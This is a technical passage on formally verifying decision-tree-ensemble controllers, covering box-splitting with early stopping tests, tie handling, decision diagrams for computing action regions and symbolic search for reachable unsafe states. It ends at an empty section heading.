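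In the paper's example, actions 1 and 2 have accumulated scores of 10 and −3, and two trees remain. The leaves of one tree are (3, 5), (8, 5), (4, 2) and (1, 8), so action 2 can gain at most 7 points on action 1, at the leaf (1, 8). The leaves of the other tree are (6, 2), (−1, 4), (3, 4) and (2, 7), where action 2 can gain at most 5. Because action 1 leads by 13 and action 2 can gain at most 7 + 5 = 12, the program assigns the whole box to action 1. Without this test, it might have had to split the box into as many as 16 pieces. Action 1 wins by only one point in a state that reaches (1, 8) and (2, 7), where the totals are 13 and 12.

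Applied to the running example, the leader test leaves three final boxes instead of six.

| Box | Accumulated (a, b) | Lead | Rival's possible gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all states | (0, 0) | none | 4.5 for b | split at x = 5 |
| x < 5 | (3, 0) | a by 3 | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 | assign to a |
| x ≥ 5 | (0, 2) | b by 2 | 3 + 0 = 3 | split at y = 4 |
| x ≥ 5, y < 4 | (0, 4) | b by 4 | 0 | assign to b |
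| x ≥ 5, y ≥ 4 | (3, 2) | a by 1 | 0.5 | assign to a |

These are the boxes of the three-leaf tree that has the same regions as the ensemble. The program never has to visit tree 3.

Schubert and Höller's other early test uses bounds on each action's total. For each node T and action i, the program computes in advance the lowest and highest scores for i in any leaf below T. Adding the lowest scores over the current nodes gives a lower bound L_i on the total for i, and adding the highest gives an upper bound U_i. For a tree that has reached a leaf, both values are the leaf's score. The test stops if some action i has an L_i at least as high as the U_j of every other action j.

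The bounds need less memory than the potentials. With 20 actions, the program stores 40 numbers per node for the bounds and a table of 20 × 20 = 400 for the potentials.

### What the early tests miss

Neither early test is always better than the other. In the paper's example, action 1 has a lower bound of 10 + 1 − 1 = 10 and action 2 has an upper bound of −3 + 8 + 7 = 12, so the bounds test does not stop. The bounds test combines action 1's lowest score in the second tree, from the leaf (−1, 4), with action 2's highest, from the leaf (2, 7), but no state can reach both leaves. The potentials avoid this mistake because they compare the two actions within the same leaf.

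A smaller case shows the same weakness. Suppose the accumulated scores are (1, 0) and the one remaining tree has the leaves (5, 5) and (0, 0). Action a leads by 1, and each leaf adds the same score to both actions, so b cannot catch up and the leader test stops. But the bounds test does not stop, because a's total is between 1 and 6, b's is between 0 and 5, and these ranges overlap.

The bounds test does better than the leader test when the current leader is certain to lose. With accumulated scores of (0, 3) and remaining leaves (5, 0) and (6, 1), b leads by 3 but a can gain 5 on b, so the leader test does not stop. The bounds put a's total between 5 and 6 and b's between 3 and 4, so the bounds test stops and returns a.

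Comparing potentials for every action, not only the current leader, could give the benefits of both tests. In the last example, if a is the candidate, b starts 3 ahead but its potential against a is −5, so b must finish at least 2 behind. This broader test would stop whenever the bounds test does, except possibly when scores tie, because the potential P_T(j, i) is never more than j's highest score below T minus i's lowest. It needs no new tables, but for n actions it makes up to n(n − 1) comparisons at each step instead of n − 1. Schubert and Höller do not include it among their tests.

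Even this broader test would miss some base cases, because potentials and bounds cover all the leaves below a node, including those the current box rules out. Suppose the program resolves tree 3 first in the running example and reaches the box x < 2. The controller picks a everywhere in this box, but neither early test stops there, because both still allow for tree 1's leaf (0, 2), which requires x ≥ 5. Both stop one step later, after the program has moved tree 1 to its "yes" leaf. The whole state space is a base case for a exactly when the controller never picks b, so a test that recognised every base case would have to decide whether the controller ever picks b, which is NP-hard.

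The order of the trees therefore affects the number of boxes. In the running example, the order 3, 1, 2 gives four final boxes, because the program splits at x = 2 before it can determine that this threshold is irrelevant. Starting with tree 2 gives three boxes, but they differ from the three in the table because the program assigns the whole box y ≥ 4, with 60 states, to a.

Schubert and Höller tried two orders, depth-first and round-robin, but did not define them. Depth-first presumably follows one tree down to a leaf before starting on the next, which would quickly replace that tree's range of possible scores with exact values. Round-robin presumably moves each tree down one level in turn, which would narrow the ranges of all the trees gradually. Which order leads to earlier stops probably depends on how much of the score difference the first few trees account for.

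### Tied scores

Schubert and Höller define the controller's choice as an action with the highest total, but this does not specify which action it chooses when two tie. Such ties can plausibly occur. For example, if four trees all have leaves of (1, 0) or (0, 1), the two actions tie in any state where two trees return (1, 0) and the other two return (0, 1).

The all-leaves test always stops, but it returns the correct action only if it breaks ties the same way as the controller. The leader test may not stop when actions tie. If all the trees have reached leaves and the accumulated scores are (3, 3), the lead and the sum of the potentials are both 0. The test stops only if that sum is smaller than the lead, so it does not stop, although there is nothing left to split. Schubert and Höller's proof that this test always stops at the leaves therefore holds only if no two actions tie for the highest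 total.

The bounds test can stop too early because it accepts equality. If the accumulated scores for a and b are (3, 0) and the remaining leaves are (0, 3) and (0, 0), a's total is exactly 3 and b's is at most 3, so the test stops and returns a. But a and b tie in states that reach the leaf (0, 3), and if the controller breaks the tie in favour of b, the program puts those states in the wrong region.

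As Schubert and Höller word it, the bounds test can return the wrong action even without ties. It compares the largest lower bound with the "second-largest upper bound", which may belong to the same action. For example, suppose actions a and b have accumulated scores of (5, 0) and the remaining leaves are (0, 0) and (0, 7). The upper bounds are 5 for a and 7 for b, so the second-largest is a's own. Since a's lower bound is also 5, the test stops and returns a, although b wins by 7 to 5 in the second leaf. The test should instead compare the largest lower bound with the highest upper bound among the other actions, which is how Schubert and Höller describe the basic idea.

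Building in the controller's tie rule makes both early tests exact. A common rule is that the action listed first wins, which the Python numerical library NumPy follows when finding the position of a maximum. Under this rule, a candidate action may tie with actions listed after it but must strictly beat those listed before it. The bounds test therefore requires L_i ≥ U_j for later actions j and L_i > U_j for earlier ones. In the leader test, the potentials may equal the lead for later actions but must be smaller for earlier ones, and if several actions share the highest accumulated score, the first of them is the leader. Both tests then always stop at the leaves and return the controller's action.

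Some software has no fixed rule for breaking ties. For example, the machine-learning library TensorFlow has an older function for finding the position of a maximum, and the function's documentation guarantees no particular result for ties. If a controller uses such a function, a verifier could add each tied state to the region of every action that ties there. The regions would then overlap, but a safety proof based on them would hold whichever of the tied actions the software returned.

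Leaving tied states out of every region would be dangerous, because the proof would ignore what the controller does in them. This could happen with Veritas, the solver that Jain and colleagues use to find states where a controller picks a given action. Veritas searches for a state where that action beats all the others by a positive margin, and no action does so in a tie.

### VoTE, an earlier box-splitting method

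Box-splitting is older than its use for controllers. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani introduced a version for random forests, implemented in a tool called VoRF, in *Formal Verification of Random Forests in Safety-Critical Applications*. In 2019, they extended it to gradient boosting and renamed it VoTE, for "Verifier of Tree Ensembles". VoTE builds the non-empty leaf combinations one tree at a time, adding up their scores as it goes. Each finished box is an equivalence class, a set of inputs that all produce the same output.

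This is essentially Schubert and Höller's recursion with the all-leaves test, except that VoTE does not group the boxes by action. A separate component checks each box against a required property and stops at the first violation, which it returns as a counterexample. The properties concern single outputs, so VoTE does not model how an action changes the state.

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani describe VoTE as practical for up to 25 trees of depth up to 20 when there are few input variables. They reached these sizes on the vehicle-collision task, which has six inputs, by checking small boxes around test points. Their check that every predicted probability lies between 0 and 1 better indicates how long computing regions would take, because it covers the whole input range. For random forests, this check took a fraction of a second because simple bounds on the output were enough. For gradient boosting,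 the bounds were too loose, so VoTE had to go through every equivalence class. With 25 trees, this took 9 seconds at depth 5, 917 seconds at depth 10 and 8,750 seconds at depth 15.

The method can handle only much smaller ensembles when there are many inputs. On 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, VoTE could list all the equivalence classes for four trees of depth 10, but Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani stopped the five-tree run after 72 hours. With so many variables, different trees rarely test the same ones, so few leaf combinations contradict each other and VoTE can discard few of them.

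They also found that VoTE often ran faster if it visited the smaller part of each split first. On the digits, this made the checks around test images about 5.4 to 12.1 times faster than always starting with the left child. It made the full-range check for gradient boosting at most about 1.2 times faster. The gains probably differ because a check can end as soon as it finds a violation, but every model passed the full-range check, so VoTE had to visit every box. Computing action regions also requires visiting every box, so the order should matter little there.

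### Splitting only when the bounds are inconclusive

The original VoTE computed output bounds once and, if they were inconclusive, listed every equivalence class. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani combined the two steps in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles*. For each box, the new version computes bounds on the output and returns "pass", "fail" or "unsure". Only if the answer is "unsure" does it split the box by the leaves of another tree and compute new bounds for each piece. Schubert and Höller use the same kind of bounds, but their program can stop after any node, while VoTE resolves a whole tree between checks.

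For 25 trees of depth 15 on the collision task, the time fell from 576 to 5 seconds for gradient boosting and from 1,637 to 2 seconds for a random forest. On the digits, where the checks allowed changes within a window of 5 × 5 pixels, a random forest of 50 trees of depth 5 took 91 seconds instead of 21,041. The time fell less for gradient boosting, from 689 to 183 seconds with 75 trees of depth 10.

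The new version could also allow every pixel to change slightly at once. It handled up to 50 trees of depth 10 in this setting, taking 7,636 seconds for the random forest and 23,292 for gradient boosting, but Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani report no result for 75 trees of that depth. The difficulty varied greatly between images, and in one of the slower runs a single image took 34% of the time. Each check covered only a small box around one image and could end at the first violation, so these results do not mean that one could compute the regions of a 50-tree controller with 784 variables.

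Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2021), in *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles*, later applied VoTE to something closer to a controller. They trained ensembles to imitate 45 neural networks from a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, which advises a pilot to turn left, turn right or do nothing. Each ensemble had 200 trees of depth 10. They then checked ten requirements. One was that after a "weak left" advisory, with a large vertical separation, the system must either repeat that advisory or report that there is no conflict. Most checks took about a second, although one requirement took about ten minutes.

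Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani removed every example that violated a requirement from the training data, and the ensembles agreed with the networks on more than 95% of held-out examples. VoTE still found violations in 7 of the 175 checks with a reported result, so training a controller only on permitted decisions did not prevent all violations.

VoTE also uses little memory. Its recursion is never deeper than the number of trees, so Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani conclude that memory use grows linearly with that number. In their slowest test on the digits, with 75 trees of depth 5, VoTE needed 68 megabytes, whereas a rival verifier called Silva needed 51,328. Checks on different boxes are independent, and running them on 32 cores cut the time for this test from 7,860 to 296 seconds, although the number of images that exceeded the limit of 60 seconds per image rose from 84 to 95. VoTE can discard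 a box as soon as it has checked it, but a program that computes action regions has to keep the states of every box, so its memory use depends on how compactly it can store them.

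## Computing the regions with decision diagrams

The box-splitting program uses binary decision diagrams (BDDs) only to store its results, but Schubert and Höller's other method for computing action regions uses decision diagrams throughout. It turns every tree into a diagram, adds the diagrams and extracts the regions from the sum, so it never handles boxes one at a time.

### Binary decision diagrams

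A BDD is a graph that represents a function from bits to 0 or 1. If each state is encoded in bits, the function can represent a set of states by returning 1 for the codes of states in the set and 0 for all other codes. The graph has two end nodes, or terminals, labelled 0 and 1. Every other node tests one bit and has one edge for each value of that bit. To check whether a state belongs to the set, one starts at the root, follows the edges that match the state's bits and reads the label of the terminal reached.

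In the running example, x ranges from 0 to 9 and needs four bits: x₃, x₂, x₁ and x₀, worth 8, 4, 2 and 1. The BDD for x < 5 tests them in that order:

- If x₃ is 1, x is at least 8, so the result is 0. Otherwise, go to x₂.
- If x₂ is 0, x is at most 3, so the result is 1. Otherwise, go to x₁.
- If x₁ is 1, x is 6 or 7, so the result is 0. Otherwise, go to x₀.
- If x₀ is 0, x is 4 and the result is 1. If it is 1, x is 5 and the result is 0.

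Graphs of this kind existed before 1986, when Bryant gave them their modern form in *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation* by requiring every path to test the bits in the same order, although a path may skip some. Two rules then shrink the graph. The merge rule keeps one copy of any repeated subgraph. The delete rule removes a node if both of its edges lead to the same place, because the bit it tests makes no difference there.

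Once neither rule applies, the diagram is canonical, meaning each function has exactly one BDD for a given order of the bits. Two sets are equal exactly when they have the same BDD, and a set is empty exactly when its BDD is just the terminal 0. A program can check for emptiness in constant time, so building the diagram must be the hard part. Schubert and Höller conclude that building the BDD of a function is at least NP-hard.

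This property also means that the order in which the box-splitting program processes the trees can't affect its final output. In the running example, different orders gave three or four boxes but the same BDDs for the two regions.

To intersect two sets, a program walks through both BDDs at once, starting from the two roots. It takes whichever tested bit comes first in the order, solves the problem separately for the values 0 and 1, and joins the two results with a new node. At the terminals, it returns 1 only if both are 1. Unions work the same way with "or" instead of "and". The program stores the result for every pair of nodes it visits, so the number of steps is at most proportional to the product of the two diagrams' sizes, regardless of how many states the sets contain.

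Counting is also fast. The share of bit patterns that lead from a node to 1 is the average of the shares of its two children. Working upwards through the BDD for x < 5 gives 1/2 at x₀, 1/4 at x₁, 5/8 at x₂ and 5/16 at x₃. With 16 patterns in total, five satisfy x < 5, which are the values 0 to 4.

### Turning whole numbers and constraints into bits

Schubert and Höller encode a variable with k possible values in ⌈log₂ k⌉ bits, the fewest that can give each value its own code. A variable with a million values takes 20 bits. The Transport task has 12 variables with 10 or 16 values each, so each variable takes 4 bits and a state takes 48.

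The BDD of an interval needs at most two nodes per bit. It tests the bits from highest to lowest, and the bits tested so far may match the start of the lower limit, the upper limit or both. If they match neither, the result is already certain. The highest bit needs only one node, so an interval on a four-bit variable needs at most seven. The BDD of a box places the diagrams of its intervals one below the other, so any box in Transport takes at most 12 × 7 = 84 nodes, even if it contains trillions of states. The BDD of a region made of many boxes can still be large.

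If the number of values isn't a power of two, some codes don't represent any state. The variable x, for example, has ten values but 16 codes. If a diagram for "x ≥ 5 and y < 4" doesn't enforce the upper limit of x, it accepts 11 × 4 = 44 bit patterns, of which only 20 are states. A program has to remove the extra patterns before counting states, by intersecting the diagram with the set of valid codes. The extra patterns don't affect a search that starts from real states if, as Schubert and Höller assume, no update takes a variable outside its range.

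The environment's guards and updates must also be encoded as BDDs. A guard may combine several variables, as in 2x + y ≤ 7, and an update such as load′ = load + 1 is an equation between a variable's current and next values. Schubert and Höller give every variable a second set of bits for its next value and encode linear constraints with a method that Bartzis and Bultan published in 2003.

One can build such a diagram by following the steps of addition by hand. To check whether x + y = 7, one adds the lowest bits of x and y, compares the last bit of the result with the last bit of 7, and carries 0 or 1 to the next position. Only the carry matters for the remaining bits, so the diagram needs to distinguish two cases between positions. With larger coefficients the carry can take more values, but a wider range for the variables only adds positions.

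### How the order of the bits affects size

This works only if the diagram tests bits with the same place value next to each other. A simple example is the constraint x = y between two n-bit variables. If the diagram tests each bit of x just before the matching bit of y, it needs three nodes per pair, or 3n in total. If it tests all of x first, it needs a separate branch for every value of x, because each value requires a different value of y. The total is 3 × 2ⁿ − 3 nodes. For 16-bit variables, this is 196,605 nodes instead of 48.

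Such constraints are everywhere in an environment model, because every variable that an operator doesn't change must satisfy v′ = v. The variable order matters for action regions too. If each tree in an ensemble tests one pair of variables and the order keeps each pair together, the diagram only has to separate cases with different running totals. Testing the first variable of every pair before all the second variables can multiply the number of cases.

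For some functions, such as multiplication, no variable order keeps the diagram small. *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation* notes that the worst case is exponential in the number of inputs. *Symbolic Boolean Manipulation with Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams*, a set of lecture slides, reports 40,563,945 nodes for all the outputs of a 16-bit multiplier, with the count growing by a factor of 2.86 for each extra bit. The planning tasks avoid this particular problem because their guards and updates multiply variables only by constants.

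Finding a good variable order is hard. Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues note in *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams* (2025) that deciding whether a better one exists is NP-complete. Programs therefore use heuristics such as sifting, which repeatedly swaps neighbouring variables in a finished diagram and keeps the changes that make it smaller.

### Adding the trees as diagrams

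An algebraic decision diagram (ADD) follows the same rules as a BDD, but its terminals can hold any values. It is also canonical for a fixed order. Schubert and Höller use score vectors as terminals and compute the regions in four steps:

1. Turn each tree into an ADD. A leaf becomes a terminal with the leaf's score vector. For an inner node that tests x < α, the program rounds α up to a whole number, builds the BDD of the test and uses it to choose between the ADDs of the two subtrees.
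2. Add the ADDs of all the trees. This uses the same walk through pairs of nodes as an intersection, but adds the two score vectors when it reaches the terminals.
3. Replace each total with the action that has the highest score in it, and reduce the diagram again.
4. For each action, replace that action with 1 and all others with 0. The result is the BDD of the action's region.

In the running example, the three trees test x < 5, y < 4 and x < 2. If the variable order puts the bits of x before those of y, the trees' ADDs have four, two and three decision nodes. The sum of the ADDs has 11 decision nodes and five terminals: (3, 2), (6, 0), (3, 2.5), (6, 0.5) and (0, 4.5). Six leaf combinations are non-empty, but two of them share a terminal because both have the total (3, 2.5).

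The third step replaces the first four totals with a and the last with b. Every path with x < 5 now ends in a, so the delete rule removes the y tests on those paths and the node that separated x < 2 from the rest. Six decision nodes remain, four for x and two for y. Replacing b with 1 and a with 0 gives the BDD for x ≥ 5 and y < 4, the same region that box splitting found.

The regions are exact because adding two ADDs adds their values for every bit pattern. Ties are easier to handle than in the early tests for base cases because the method compares complete totals. It only needs to apply the controller's tie rule in the third step.

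The drawback of the ADD method is that it can identify irrelevant differences only after computing them. It adds tree 3, creates separate terminals for its effect and then merges them, whereas box splitting with the leader test never visits tree 3.

### Using a library that only stores numbers

Schubert and Höller build their diagrams with CUDD, a library that allows only floating-point numbers as ADD terminals. They therefore try two ways of representing score vectors.

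The "point-wise" version builds an ADD for each action in each tree, then sums each action's ADDs across the trees. It combines these totals into another ADD that gives the highest total for each state. An action's region is the set of states where its total equals this maximum. In the running example, the maximum is 4.5 when x ≥ 5 and y < 4, and only b reaches it. The drawback is that each tree's tests are repeated for every action, so a task with 20 actions needs 20 copies of every tree.

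If two actions tie for the highest total, the state is in both regions. This is the safe treatment for a controller without a fixed tie-breaking rule.

The "vector" version keeps a single diagram per tree and uses numbers as labels. The numbers 0 and 1 stand for false and true, the next ones for the actions, and the rest for score vectors listed in a separate table. To add two terminals, the program looks up both vectors, adds them and returns the number of the result, creating a new entry if the vector isn't in the table yet. In the running example, a and b get the numbers 2 and 3. The trees' leaves contain four different vectors, and adding the trees in order creates six more, so the table uses the numbers 4 to 13. Only five of these ten vectors appear in the final sum.

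The vector version avoids the duplicate copies but has to look up and store every distinct vector, including intermediate ones. Rounding can add entries to the table, because floating-point sums may differ in the last digit depending on the order of addition. Two totals that should be equal would then get different numbers, and their subgraphs would not merge.

### Why the sum can exhaust memory

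A diagram with t terminals needs at least t − 1 decision nodes, because each decision node has only two outgoing edges. The number of distinct totals therefore limits how small the diagram for the sum can be, whatever the variable order.

In gradient boosting, leaves usually hold scores with many decimal places, so different leaf combinations rarely have the same total. The eight-tree ensemble for California housing data had 385,214 non-empty leaf combinations. If all their totals differed, the diagram for the sum would need at least 385,213 decision nodes. Even if each further tree only doubled this number, nine more trees would bring it to about 197 million nodes, or more than 4 gigabytes at 32 bytes per node.

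When each tree casts one whole vote, there are far fewer possible totals. For example, 100 trees voting among three actions can produce only 5,151 different totals. The diagram can still become very large, because many different patterns of tests can lead to the same total.

The final regions may be small even when the sum is huge, so a program can run out of memory before it finds them. Schubert and Höller count four benchmark controllers for which box splitting finished but both ADD versions ran out of their 4 gigabytes of memory. Their results list a fifth for which both ADD versions failed. One of the controllers, for Transport, has 20 trees of depth up to 15. Schubert and Höller avoid much of this growth by computing the sum only for the states that a search has reached.

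### Turning a random forest into one diagram

Several other methods use one yes/no variable per threshold instead of testing the bits of the variables, so x < 5 takes one node rather than four. This makes the diagram easier to read, but it allows contradictory paths, such as one on which x < 2 is true and x < 5 is false. The ordinary reduction rules treat the yes/no variables as independent, so they do not remove these paths.

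Thresholds are also poorly suited to tracking the effects of actions. Suppose x < 5 is true and an operator adds 1 to x. The condition stays true if x was 3 but becomes false if x was 4. The bits determine the next state exactly, so they suit a search over whole runs. Thresholds are enough for questions about single decisions.

Gossen and Steffen (2021), in *Algebraic aggregation of random forests*, use threshold variables to turn a forest of voting trees into one ADD. Their first diagram records each tree's vote in order, the second records only the number of votes for each class, and the third records only the winning class. They then remove contradictory paths to get a fourth. For a forest of three trees that identifies iris species, the four diagrams have 108, 79, 64 and 50 nodes. A BDD for a single species, which corresponds to an action region, has only 15 nodes.

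On larger forests, the vote-count diagrams grew too large until Gossen and Steffen also removed contradictory paths during the addition. This made the final diagrams much smaller than the forests. The table shows results for forests of 10,000 trees, including the average number of steps needed to classify one example.

| Dataset | Nodes in forest | Nodes in diagram | Steps in forest | Steps in diagram |
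|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 135,952 | 1,267 | 44,044 | 7.0 |
| Balance Scale | 2,158,330 | 144 | 80,277 | 8.2 |
| Vote | 988,358 | 1,148 | 69,217 | 8.3 |
| Breast Cancer | 5,494,682 | 3,760 | 130,361 | 17.7 |

These problems are small. A Balance Scale input is four whole numbers from 1 to 5, so only 625 inputs are possible, and thousands of extra trees cannot add many new distinctions between them. Gossen and Steffen warn that many different tests could make the diagrams grow exponentially.

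A later comparison from the same university, *An Efficient Compilation-Based Approach to Explaining Random Forests Through Decision Trees* (Murtovi, Schlüter and Steffen, 2025), found this growth in much smaller forests. It used 19 datasets and forests of 15 to 100 trees with a depth of 4. On a dataset with 29 variables, a forest of 15 trees had 465 nodes, but its ADD had 9,286,188, even with an early-stopping rule that works like the leader test, applied to vote counts. Schubert and Höller do not describe such a rule for their ADDs, though it could remove some totals before the last tree.

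Murtovi and colleagues compared this ADD method with a recursive one that closely resembles box splitting. The recursive method attaches each tree to the leaves of the previous ones, skips tests whose answers are already known, and shares identical subtrees. It also has a more precise stopping test, which checks what each remaining tree can return within the current box. In the running example, this test would detect that a wins everywhere in the box x < 2, which both of Schubert and Höller's early tests miss.

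The precise test takes longer to run. On average, the recursive method was 9.5 times as fast as the ADD method with a simple vote-count test and 8.3 times as fast with the precise test alone. Using the precise test only when it seemed likely to succeed made the method 12.5 times as fast as the ADD method. The fastest version, at 13.6 times, also chose as the next tree the one with the fewest leaves still reachable, but its results were about three times as large as the ADDs.

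The recursive method was slower than the ADD method on only one dataset, "ring", where it took 3,423 seconds and produced 107 million nodes. The ADD method took 150 seconds and produced 190,706 nodes, probably because its fixed variable order let it merge many subgraphs that the recursive method had to build separately. Recursion is therefore a better default for these forests, but an ADD can be much faster and smaller when different parts of the state space repeat the same pattern.

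### Counting where a decision is sensitive

Naik and colleagues use ADDs to measure how often an ensemble's output depends on chosen variables, such as a loan applicant's age or sex. Their tool, XCount, works with the grid cells formed by the thresholds. A cell is sensitive if changing only the chosen variables, and crossing at most a given number of thresholds, can change the output by more than a given gap. In their small example, two trees divide the inputs into nine cells. Two neighbouring cells have outputs of −15 and 70, so both are sensitive when the gap is 80.

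The direct method adds all the trees into one ADD, makes a copy with new variables for the chosen inputs, and subtracts one from the other. It then converts the result into a BDD that marks the large differences, and counts the marked cells. Naik and colleagues found that the sum became too large for memory as the ensembles grew. XCount instead fixes the chosen inputs to one pair of settings at a time, which rules out many branches. For each pair, it subtracts one of each tree's two diagrams from the other, then adds the differences across the trees. A tree that gives the same output for both settings adds nothing to the sum. XCount then combines the overlapping counts by random sampling, with a guaranteed limit on the likely error.

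The test set had 3,194 problems, with ensembles of 10 to 100 trees, a limit of 30 minutes and 4 gigabytes of memory.

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| XCount | 1,552 |
| Ganak, an exact general-purpose counter | 721 |
| ApproxMC, an approximate general-purpose counter | 579 |
| One ADD for the whole ensemble | 153 |

In a separate experiment on 509 problems from one dataset, XCount solved 345. It solved 197 when it added the trees before subtracting, so keeping the intermediate diagrams small accounted for much of the gain. XCount still solved fewer than half of the problems with more than 400 distinct tests.

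Its counts are approximate and give every cell the same weight, however many states the cell contains, so they cannot replace action regions in a safety proof. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* instead measures the share of the input space, using boxes and a constraint solver in place of ADDs. Its lower and upper bounds are valid whenever the user stops the computation.

### Making controllers easier to read

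Chakraborty and colleagues start from a controller given as a table of states and actions. They train a decision tree that reproduces the table exactly and convert it into a predicate decision diagram, a BDD-like graph whose nodes contain the tree's tests and whose terminals contain actions. They then improve the order of the tests by sifting, remove contradictory branches, and simplify the diagram by ignoring inputs outside the table.

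Across 25 controllers, these diagrams had on average (geometric mean) 77% fewer decision nodes than BDDs over bits and 16% fewer than the trees. Two controllers account for nearly all of the reduction relative to trees. Of these two, the one for heating ten rooms went from 8,648 nodes as a tree to 344 as a diagram, and the one for traffic went from 6,286 to 2,350. The average change over the other 23 was close to zero.

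A fixed order can make a diagram much larger than the original tree. Converting the largest tree, which had 85,685 decision nodes, into an ordered diagram increased the number of nodes to 1,304,402. Sifting reduced this to 496,033, and removing contradictory branches reduced it to 73,139. The bit-level BDD was smaller, at 59,217 nodes. But a BDD can also be larger than a list of the states it describes. For a controller in a Blocksworld task, the bit-level BDD had 4,043 nodes for a table of 1,124 states.

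The last simplification step preserves the action in every state of the original table but may change the tree's action in other states. If the table omits a state that the controller can reach, a proof about the simplified diagram may not hold for the tree.

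## Using the regions to search for reachable unsafe states

Once a verifier has a BDD for each action region, it can follow the controller from all the start states at once. Schubert and Höller do this with symbolic search, which explores a state space by operating on whole sets of states. In each round, the program takes all the states it has just reached, splits them by the action the controller picks, and computes every possible next state. The number of operations in a round doesn't depend on the number of states, although each operation takes longer if the diagrams are larger.

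### Storing what the actions do

An operator's transition relation is the set of all pairs (s, s′) such that the operator can turn state s into state s′. The BDD for this relation tests the current and next bits of the variables, and combines the operator's guard with one equation for each variable's next value.

In the running example, suppose that action a raises x by 1 and action b raises y by 1. Neither variable can exceed 9, so the two relations are:

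- for a: x ≤ 8, x′ = x + 1 and y′ = y;
- for b: y ≤ 8, x′ = x and y′ = y + 1.

The relation for a contains 90 pairs of states. It needs the equation y′ = y because otherwise y could take any value after the action.

An action with several operators has several relations, which a program can merge or keep separate. Separate relations have smaller BDDs, but the program has to apply them one by one, as *Symbolic Model Checking in External Memory* (2025) points out. Schubert and Höller keep them separate. The choice affects only time and memory, because applying the relations separately and combining the results gives the same states as applying the merged relation.

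### Computing all next states at once

The image of a set S under a relation T is the set of all states that T allows as the next state from some state in S. Brand, Bäck and Laarman (2022), in *A Decision Diagram Operation for Reachability*, write it as

Image(S, T) = (∃v: S(v) ∧ T(v, v′))[v′ := v],

where v stands for the current bits and v′ for the next bits. The program computes it in three steps:

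1. It intersects S with T, which leaves only the pairs whose current state is in S.
2. It removes the current bits, keeping each next state that at least one state in S leads to. To remove a bit from a BDD, the program sets the bit to 0 in one copy and to 1 in another, and takes the union of the two.
3. It renames the next bits as current bits, so that it can use the result as the starting set of the next round.

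For example, let S be the four states with x = 5 and y ≤ 3. Intersecting S with the relation for b leaves four pairs, from (5, 0) → (5, 1) to (5, 3) → (5, 4). Removing the current-state bits and renaming the next-state bits gives the states with x = 5 and y from 1 to 4.

The intersection can be much larger than the final result because it contains both sets of bits. Somenzi's *Binary Decision Diagrams* describes how to combine the first two steps in a single walk through the diagrams, so the program never has to store the full intersection. The walk can also skip trying 1 for a bit if setting it to 0 already makes the result true. Brand and colleagues note that computing images is NP-complete in general but often efficient in practice.

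### The search

The search keeps two sets. The reached set contains every state found so far, and the frontier contains the states to expand next.

1. Set both the reached set and the frontier to the start states.
2. If the frontier contains an unsafe state, stop and report that the controller is unsafe.
3. Remove all goal states from the frontier.
4. For each action, intersect the frontier with the action's region and compute the image of the result under each of the action's operators.
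5. Combine these images and remove every state that is already in the reached set. The remaining states are the new frontier.
6. If the new frontier is empty, stop and report that the controller is safe. Otherwise, add it to the reached set and go back to step 2.

Only step 4 involves the controller. Without the intersection, the search would cover everything that any controller could do. Step 3 removes goal states so that the search ignores whatever happens after a run reaches the goal. The order of steps 2 and 3 matters only for states that are both unsafe and goals. Schubert and Höller count such states as violations, so they test for unsafe states first. Removing goal states first would miss these violations.

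The search always ends, because there are finitely many states and every round except the last adds at least one to the reached set. It finds each state by a shortest route, so the number of rounds depends on the number of steps needed to reach the most distant state.

A search that runs out of time without finding an unsafe run still proves that all runs up to the length it has fully covered are safe. Schubert and Höller could not determine whether one Blocksworld controller with eight blocks was safe, but they showed that it has no unsafe run of 28 steps or fewer.

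### The running example

Let the start states be those with x ≤ 4 and y ≤ 3. A state is unsafe if x ≥ 6 and y < 4, and it is a goal if x = 9 and y ≥ 4. As before, the controller picks action b when x ≥ 5 and y < 4, and action a everywhere else.

| Round | Frontier | Action | New states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x ≤ 4, y ≤ 3 (20 states) | a | x = 5, y ≤ 3 (4 states) |
| 2 | x = 5, y ≤ 3 (4 states) | b | (5, 4) |
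| 3 | (5, 4) | a | (6, 4) |
| 4 | (6, 4) | a | (7, 4) |
| 5 | (7, 4) | a | (8, 4) |
| 6 | (8, 4) | a | (9, 4) |
| 7 | (9, 4) | none, because this is a goal | none |

The controller is safe. It moves right until x = 5, then up until y = 4, then right again, passing just above the unsafe states. The search reaches 29 of the 100 states, and none of them is unsafe.

These 29 states also make it easy to check the result without repeating the search. They include every start state and no unsafe state, and every step the controller takes from a non-goal state in the set stays in the set. Confirming this requires computing only one round of images.

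Now suppose that action a may raise x by either 1 or 2. This gives a second operator, with x ≤ 7, x′ = x + 2 and y′ = y. In the first round, the program applies both operators to all 20 start states, and the new frontier contains the states with y ≤ 3 and x = 5 or 6. The four states with x = 6 are unsafe, so the search stops at the start of the second round. The action regions have not changed, so the controller still picks b at x = 5, but a run can now skip x = 5 by going directly from x = 4 to x = 6.

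### Why the search must remember earlier states

Schubert and Höller describe symbolic search in general as working on the set of all states reached. Their pseudocode, however, keeps only the latest frontier, does not remove states seen earlier, and reports that the controller is safe when two successive frontiers are equal. If a truck starts at location 1 and shuttles between locations 1 and 2, the frontiers alternate between {1} and {2}, so two successive frontiers are never equal and the search never ends.

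Any answer the pseudocode gives is still correct. If two successive frontiers are equal, all later ones are the same and no new state can appear. But even when the pseudocode ends, it can take longer than the version with a reached set. In the safe version of the running example, it has to follow the longest run, which takes 13 steps from (0, 0) to the goal at (9, 4). With a reached set, the search finds (9, 4) after six steps, because (4, 3) is also a start state.

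The program doesn't have to remove old states from the frontier as long as it records them. Somenzi notes that the next frontier can be any set that contains all the new states and otherwise only states already reached. Expanding some states again may save time, because a larger set can have a smaller BDD. For example, if x has four bits, the set x ≤ 7 depends on only one of them, while the set x = 5 depends on all four.

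### Recovering an unsafe run

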